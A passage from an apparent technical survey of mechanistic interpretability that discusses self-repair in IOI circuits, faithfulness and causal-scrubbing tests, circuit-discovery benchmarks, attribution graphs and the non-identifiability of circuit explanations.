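Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

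Another part comes from neurons that erase what a head wrote. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often do much of the erasing on a given token, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can tolerate incomplete repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would still stand out. This argument doesn't apply to components near the cut-off, or to tasks like IOI, where the repair is nearly complete.

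### Whether backups switch on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablation are already active before it, working against the signal that the ablation removes. On this account, they are not "backups" in the sense of components that do nothing until another one fails. The paper studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for about half of the preference for the right verdict.

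Instead of deleting the core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activations in steps. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the neurons keep their normal values, at 0 they carry no information about the verdict, and at −1 they have the values they would take for the opposite verdict. A component that switches on would contribute a constant amount until some dose and then rise. One that always responds to the core would follow a straight line:

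$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$ to the right verdict, $\gamma_r$ measures its response to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the core's signal weakened. Seven of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small that the intervention could affect followed the same pattern.

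Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so 68 out of 81 doesn't estimate the rate among components in general. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's results might suggest. One likely reason is that replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

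*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the IOI backups dormant, but its measurements fit a continuous response better. The eight backups together contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation and 1.68 after it, and their contribution grew as more Name Movers were ablated.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that self-repair involves more than one process. The experiment removed ten retrieval heads, which bring in information from earlier text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Other heads had been suppressing the retrieved answer, and almost all of that suppression was gone by the tenth removal. Backup heads also contributed more, but not when only the direct connections to them from the retrieval heads were cut, so they must respond to some other effect of the removal. Standing opposition therefore explains part of self-repair, but one true-or-false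 task and one IOI circuit aren't enough to show that it explains all of it.

### What a null result says about necessity

If other components take over a component's work only after it is ablated, the behaviour doesn't require that component, but the intact network may still rely on it. The Name Movers are an example. A researcher who wants to remove the behaviour mainly needs to know that it survives the ablation, but this result is of very little help in explaining how the network normally produces the behaviour.

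Redundancy in normal operation supports a different conclusion. When two components are both active and either would be enough, the model needs at least one of them, but not a particular one. An explanation of the normal computation has to include both. The two MLPs in the Greater-Than task are a partial example, since intervening on both together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

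When a second component counteracts the first even in the undamaged network, the first component's net effect is small there too. It contributes little overall, but it still has an effect, and changing the opposing component could expose that effect in full.

### Checks and their cost

In the invented examples below, a signal $u$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and $A$ always equals $u$. Ablation sets a component to 0, and freezing holds $B$ at its clean value.

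| How the output $Y$ depends on $A$ and $B$ | Clean | Ablate $A$ | Ablate $B$ | Ablate both | Ablate $A$, freeze $B$ | Restore $A$ in corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ is irrelevant: $B = u$, $Y = B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancellation: $B = -A$, $Y = A + B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Overdetermination: $B = u$, $Y = \min(1, A+B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup: $B = \max(0, u - A)$, $Y = A + B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

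Ablating $A$ alone doesn't change the output in any of the four cases, and no other single test distinguishes all four. Freezing $B$ detects the cancellation and the backup but not the overdetermination. Restoring $A$ in the corrupted run (denoising) detects the overdetermination and the backup but not the cancellation. Ablating both components is informative only when compared with ablating $B$ alone.

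Gong and colleagues applied the freezing test to IOI. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and holding the eight backups at their normal outputs lowered it by another 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.37, so the comparison between backups and random heads is weak evidence on its own. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the divisor $S$ and avoiding zero ablation, which can change the length of the residual stream the most. Freezing combines values from intact and damaged runs, so it can create unnatural states, as any other patch can.

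One ordinary forward pass is enough to estimate every attention head's direct effect on the logits. But an early head that affects the logits only through later heads has no direct effect, so a direct effect of zero doesn't show that a head is unimportant.

Group ablations are the most general check, but they require by far the most computation, since $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. There are 487,344 groups of three heads alone, and the Name Movers are just one of them. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that builds a group by adding the component with the largest effect at each step. This can still miss overdetermination, because neither of two redundant components has any effect at the first step.

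Gong and colleagues reduce the number of measurements by starting from a known group of heads. They remove the group, then rank every other head by how much this removal increases the effect of ablating that head. This takes two ablation measurements per remaining head instead of one per subset. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact network, including its activation and the effect of ablating it alone.

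On IOI, the method ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage but lowered the figure to 40 per cent, so the method depends on starting with the right group. For other groups of heads, including those that continue repeated text, its rankings agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

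Researchers who report a null result should therefore name the components that were free to respond to the intervention. For the Name Movers, they could write: "Removing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.28 when later heads can respond, and by about 0.85 when the eight known backups are frozen." The smaller number supports the claim that the network can manage without these heads, and the larger one supports the claim that it normally uses them.

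## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

In GPT-2 small, each component receives the outputs of all earlier ones, which gives about 11,600 connections between the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and output. The code specifies this full graph exactly. A circuit is a much smaller graph, and the claim that it carries out a behaviour is a hypothesis about which connections matter. Reading the code can't test that hypothesis, because a connection can exist without carrying anything the task needs.

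To test the hypothesis, researchers run the circuit on its own. Heads inside the circuit still take input from heads outside it, so researchers must choose what the outside heads output. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's output with its average over prompts that had the same sentence pattern but three unrelated names. Ordinary IOI prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.

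### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole network and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside $C$, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with a further set of components $K$ ablated. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Faithfulness:}\quad & |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}\\
\text{Completeness:}\quad & |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C\\
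\text{Minimality:}\quad & \text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ such that}\\
& |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a network contains two parallel chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either chain is enough to produce an output of 1. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate $C_1$ in both the circuit and the network, the circuit is empty and outputs 0, while the network still has $C_2$ and outputs 1. $C_1$ is therefore incomplete, and the full explanation is $C_1$ and $C_2$ together. Removing one component from this larger circuit changes nothing, but the circuit is still minimal because each component matters once the other chain is gone. For example, after we remove $K = C_2$, removing any component of $C_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.

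On IOI prompts, the whole network has an average logit difference of 3.56. The 26-head circuit falls short of this by 0.46, so it recovers 87 per cent. Completeness is harder to measure because the 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each group of heads, and ten subsets from a greedy search for large gaps. The random subsets and the groups gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's logit difference. Removing some sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the network very differently. For minimality, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its full value. This standard is lenient because the researcher may pick whichever $K$ makes the head look most important.

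Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the network's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. One likely reason is that it leaves out both heads that raise the logit difference and heads that lower it, and these omissions offset each other. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, which its faithfulness score did not reveal.

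### Causal scrubbing

None of these criteria tests what the components compute. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) describes a test that does. The hypothesis must include a simple graph of interpretable steps and map each step to a component of the network. If two inputs give a step the same value, replacing the matching component's activation on one input with its activation on the other shouldn't affect performance. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other input shouldn't affect performance either.

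In Chan and colleagues' example, a network receives three numbers and answers "true" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results. The third number and a further component, C, don't matter. One round of the test could go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".
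2. Work backwards from the output. According to the hypothesis, D gives the same result on every input whose answer is "true", so draw another one, such as (8, 0, 4). On this input the check on the first number succeeds and the check on the second fails.
3. For A, draw an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, separately draw an input whose second number is also 3 or less, such as (7, 2, 6). For C, draw any input at all.
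4. Feed A the 4 as its first number and take its other two numbers from a random input. Feed B the 2 as its second number and fill in the rest in the same way.
5. Compute the rest of the network from these activations and compare the output with the right answer for the reference input.

Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the results. If the hypothesis swapped A and B, each component would be checking a random number, and the network would often output "false".

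A preserved output shows that the network's performance on this dataset doesn't depend on the differences treated as irrelevant under the hypothesis. Several kinds of bad hypothesis can still pass. A hypothesis under which every difference matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100 per cent without explaining anything. If the first number in the dataset is above 3 exactly when the third is even, the test can't distinguish a detector of large first numbers from a detector of even third numbers. The test also uses only how a step sorts inputs into groups, so it can't distinguish a component that signals "above 3" from one that signals "not above 3".

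Omitting components from a hypothesis can even improve its score. If a hypothesis leaves out the Negative Name Movers, the test scrambles their outputs, which can raise performance enough to hide that the hypothesis also leaves out heads the network needs. Scrambling can also remove harmful noise when it draws two correlated activations from separate random inputs.

Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial versions of their hypothesis scored 88 and 84 per cent, and the full version scored 72 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the loss with shuffled labels and 100 is the normal loss. The full version is more specific, so it permits more swaps, and a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction heads (which continue repeated text) recovered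 only 35 per cent of performance. Allowing information to travel by more routes raised this to 86 per cent. Some of that gain would be expected even if the new routes were wrong, because the revised hypothesis rules out less.

A few months later Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what such percentages meant. In a later review he called the method's results for IOI mediocre. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and recommended judging interpretability methods by how well they help with practical tasks.

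### How the score depends on the measurement

The figure of 87 per cent for IOI also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the IOI measurement:

- *Heads or connections.* Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of the heads outside it, gave much higher scores. When they also kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100 per cent. That version fits the original hypothesis best, yet it makes the circuit favour the right name more strongly than the whole network does.
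- *Replacement value.* Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for heads. Averaging over more prompts raised the score.
- *Token positions.* Ignoring the positions in the circuit's definition lowered the score.
- *Prompts.* The score was higher when the recipient's name came second in the opening clause than when it came first.

The percentage of the network's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the whole network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 83 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 238 per cent, because the second prompt scores 400 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that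 averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and that a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit reproduces the network's average much better than its behaviour on individual prompts.

Some of these disagreements have no right answer. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a Tracr network that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, whereas resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods had appeared to fail on this network because they searched with resample ablation, while the reference circuit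 used to score them was based on zero ablation. When the reference circuit was based on resample ablation too, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

In indirect object identification (IOI), zero ablation requires the circuit to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation supplies the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to predict which name. A researcher therefore has to decide which of these tasks the circuit is meant to explain before interpreting a faithfulness score.

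If a hypothesis specifies a detail, the test should match it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) does this for token positions. Older automatic methods included a connection at every position or at none. Letting a circuit include a connection at only some positions gives a better trade-off between size and faithfulness.

### Tests that a circuit can fail

Reporting a percentage doesn't establish how high it must be to accept the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the criteria into statistical tests. Let $s$ be the score on the task and $\bar C$ everything outside the circuit.

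- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the network beat each other about equally often, so that $|P(s(C) > s(M)) - \tfrac12| < 0.1$.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains is unrelated to the network's score, or $s(\bar C) \perp s(M)$.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit. This has to be true in more than 90 per cent of comparisons.

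They tested six published circuits. Two came from Tracr networks and four from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: continue repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: name the next argument of a function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
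| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests, while the induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers. But the equivalence test is an odd measure of accuracy, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the network and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the network on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half of the prompts and 5 below on the rest passes. Passing any of the three tests is also weak evidence, since it means only that the data didn't reveal a violation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss violations.

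The failures on minimality are more informative, because they show that a published circuit may contain many connections that its faithfulness score doesn't support. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes, because a head can matter even if some of its connections don't.

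Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network, and removing them did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, so neither is arbitrary. Removing either one also did more damage than ablating the entire network, a pattern that Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found for the IOI heads. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation, so the damage from removing a circuit is, on its own, a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

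### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released a benchmark in 2025 that made methods for finding circuits comparable by fixing the prompts, the ablation and the scoring. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC. The networks are GPT-2 small and versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt has a fixed partner prompt that supplies the values for ablation, and a private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

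The benchmark measures faithfulness on a scale from the fully ablated network, $\varnothing$, to the intact network:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference in logits between the prompt's answer and its partner's answer. A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, with $k$ the share of the network's connections in circuit $C_k$. Two scores then summarise the curve:

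$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the network's behaviour, and 0 is best. If every circuit scored $f = 1.5$, CPR would be 1.5, but CMD would be 0.5 because the circuits outperform the network. A high CPR may come from leaving out components that hurt performance, such as the Negative Name Movers, so CMD is the score to use when the aim is to explain the network.

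The direct way to find a circuit is to patch each connection separately, which takes one run per connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all these patches at once from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes. EAP-IG-inputs averages gradients at several points between a prompt and its partner, which makes the estimates more accurate when the network's response is nonlinear. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in the follow-up competition. The table shows CMD on the private test set for two of these and some older methods.

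| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid ensemble (2025) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
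| Stable-edge selection (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

The hybrid ensemble averages the importance scores of four methods and had the strongest CPR results in the competition. Stable-edge selection discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign from one sample of prompts to another, then uses integer programming to choose the best set from those that remain. It had the strongest CMD results overall, despite one bad score on multiple choice. Scores on IOI had little room to improve. None of the new methods has a score for ARC Challenge, the task on which the older methods leave the most unexplained.

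The two EAP rows differ only in the ablation used for the search, and on IOI in GPT-2 small the error is about ten times larger with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark evaluates every circuit with partner prompts. Using the same ablation for every evaluation makes the comparison fair and avoids the problem that Miller and colleagues described, but the circuits that score best are still circuits for that ablation.

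Measuring each connection's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit. On a network trained to contain a known IOI circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 at separating true connections from false ones, while random rankings scored 0.44. It also did badly on IOI in Qwen, although it was among the best methods on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer prompts for this method because it is slow, and that the effect of ablating one connection may not predict the effect of ablating many.

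Published circuits are also becoming less reliable as reference answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 refers to the published work on the IOI circuit and correctly lists heads 5.8 and 6.9 as induction heads. If an AI agent's analysis of GPT-2 small agrees with Wang and colleagues, the agent may have memorised their paper. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues were still arguing for standardised evaluation and listed benchmarking among the field's open problems.

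### Circuits in a replacement model

All of these circuits consist of the network's own components. In *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues instead trained a substitute for the network's MLPs and traced circuits through it. The substitute's units are easier to interpret than neurons, but a correct description of the substitute may be wrong about the original network.

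The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the estimated MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and training brings $\hat y^\ell$ close to the real MLP output $y^\ell$. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model in this way, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

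To study one prompt, they build a closer copy. They add an error term, $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, which supplies whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the normalisation divisors and each head's attention pattern (how much the head draws on each earlier position). The copy's activations and output then match the original's exactly on that prompt. Because the error term guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

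With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows, but the graph could be wrong. Suppose a real MLP outputs $2x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data. A substitute that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ would have no error on that data, but its graph would attribute half the output to $x_2$, which the real MLP doesn't use. Changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 while keeping $x_2$ at 1 would lower the real output from 2 to 0, but the substitute's output only from 2 to 1.

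Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible real case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each imitate a single layer produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the graph leaves those steps out.

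The error terms and frozen attention patterns also leave gaps. An error term enters the graph as a node with no inputs, so tracing backwards stops there. When the researchers gave a model a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. They report a "completeness score" for how much of a graph's influence comes from features instead of errors. This score is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion.

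When attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why information moved. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, shows the earlier "Sally" promoting "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the letter B leading to the answer "B", but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

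Because of these risks, Ameisen and colleagues use the graphs to form hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original network. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digit and others handle the approximate size. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92. The separate paths seem to be real, but the graph isn't enough to predict the exact result of disturbing one.

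These case studies are fairly easy tests to pass, because the researchers usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and kept the attention patterns frozen, which hid any mistake about attention. Broader measurements give a better idea of accuracy. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original network. When the researchers made the same change in the original and the copy, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors compounded from layer to layer, and the predicted effect sizes became badly inaccurate, more so with larger transcoders. Each step in a long chain of arrows therefore needs its own test, even though a single arrow is a reasonable hypothesis.

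Researchers outside Anthropic can run such tests with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library for finding and changing these circuits. Its developers have tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies as another open problem.

### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score supports a claim that particular components are sufficient for the behaviour under particular conditions. For IOI, the claim could read, "On prompts from 15 sentence patterns, the 26 heads keep 87 per cent of the average logit difference when every other head outputs its average over prompts with three unrelated names, and all MLPs stay intact." The condition about MLPs is easy to overlook because Wang and colleagues did not ablate MLPs when computing the score. The claim also needs a margin of error.

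The score doesn't show that the network needs these particular heads, and other circuits may score as well or better. It doesn't support the heads' labels either, because Wang and colleagues' formula takes a list of heads and would still give 87 per cent if we swapped the labels of the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition heads. The evidence for the labels comes from separate experiments. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each Name Mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

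An explanation gains more support if it correctly predicts a failure that nobody has seen. If GPT-2 small picks the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues repeated Mary's name by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the clause about the gift. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit doesn't cover.

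## Ruling out rival explanations

More than one circuit may pass the same test. Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit for IOI came closer to the network's average logit difference than their 26-head circuit did, so the smaller circuit would have ranked higher if that were the only measure.

An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria, apart from ones that differ only in ways that don't matter. Suppose one researcher reads a neuron as "both inputs are 1" and another reads it as "at least one input is 0". They agree about the network, because they have only swapped the labels 0 and 1 for the neuron's value. A third researcher who places the same step in a different neuron disagrees with both.

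Rival explanations must also address the same question. An account of IOI in terms of attention heads and another in terms of SAE features could both be right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour by the same method, and either propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

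### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used two methods to look for such rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

- *Circuit first.* They ran every possible subset of the neurons and connections on its own, with everything else deleted. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the recorded activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.
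- *Algorithm first.* They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and tried the possible ways of assigning the algorithms' steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

These totals probably include many near-duplicates. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, and these fall into six groups of four. Within a group, each neuron has the same value in all four readings on every possible input, and only the names of the gates differ. For example, one neuron in the first layer is 1 unless both inputs are 1 (a NAND gate), and another is 1 only if both inputs are 0 (a NOR gate). A neuron in the next layer is "NAND or NOR" in one reading and a copy of NAND in another. Its value would differ between the two readings only if NOR were 1 while NAND was 0, which no input can produce.

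Some of the remaining variety arises because the search allows only two values per neuron. The first neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, so it can be read as a NAND gate or a NOR gate, depending on where its range is divided. A reading with three values wouldn't require this choice.

More than one explanation remains after duplicates are merged. The circuit still has six interpretations that give its neurons different values. Méloux and colleagues also tried 56 XOR formulas on the same network, and four aligned perfectly. Two of the four are the other two with 0 and 1 swapped at some steps, so only two are distinct. The explanation therefore isn't identifiable, but the published counts are higher than the number of substantially different rivals.

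When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. The circuit-first counts are too low because the search saved time by skipping circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network.

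Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. The narrow final part contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output on the training images. Each of these forms a circuit for the full network when joined to the entire earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks, so the result is only weak evidence of how the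 number of rivals changes with scale.

The problem might be smaller in language models than in these networks. Language models have far more possible inputs than XOR's four, which gives more opportunities to catch a wrong explanation, and they use the same components for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, because no explanation stood out as the simplest in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one.

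### Why unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

The algorithm-first search matched steps with whole neurons. DAS also allows rotations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction rules out more complicated alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

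1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could put them in a numbered list, as with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

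The tiny network from the discussion of causal abstraction shows how the proof works. It outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1. Treating its neuron $H_1$ as the first input gave the wrong prediction on one of 16 swaps. That swap produced the activation $(0.60, 0.94)$, which no ordinary input produces, and the network output "false" where the algorithm predicted "true".

We can therefore define a map that exchanges $(0.60, 0.94)$ with $(1, 1.5)$ and leaves every other activation unchanged. Neither point ever occurs, and the network outputs "true" for the second. When a swap in the new coordinates gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, translating back gives $(1, 1.5)$, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. The IIA rises from 94 to 100 per cent, although we have learned nothing about the network.

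Sutter and colleagues do the same for all swaps at once. They choose a map that makes each coordinate a unique code for the whole activation, and therefore for the whole input. Such a map exists because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, since a lookup table can convert the code into the variable's value. A swap can combine codes from different inputs in a way that never occurs naturally, so they define the map to translate each such combination back to an unused activation that produces the predicted output.

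A 32-bit number has only about 4 billion possible values, so one coordinate can't hold a different code for every text, but it could hold one for every prompt in a typical experiment.

The algorithm can be absurd. For IOI, let $Q$ be 1 if either the repeated name came first in the opening clause or the people went to the shops, but not both, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm could store $Q$, combine it with the place to work out whether the repeated name came first, and always answer correctly. Suppose we replace $Q$ in the prompt about John and Mary at the shops with its value from the prompt about Anna and Tom in the park. $Q$ is 0 in both, so this algorithm still predicts "Mary". An algorithm that stores the position of the repeated name predicts "John" when we replace the position in the same way. If the network meets the five assumptions, one map confirms the first prediction and another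 confirms the second.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can also bend activation space. On the object-comparing task from the original DAS study, rotations worked much worse in the last layer than in the first. With the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the result no longer showed where the network stored the variable. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

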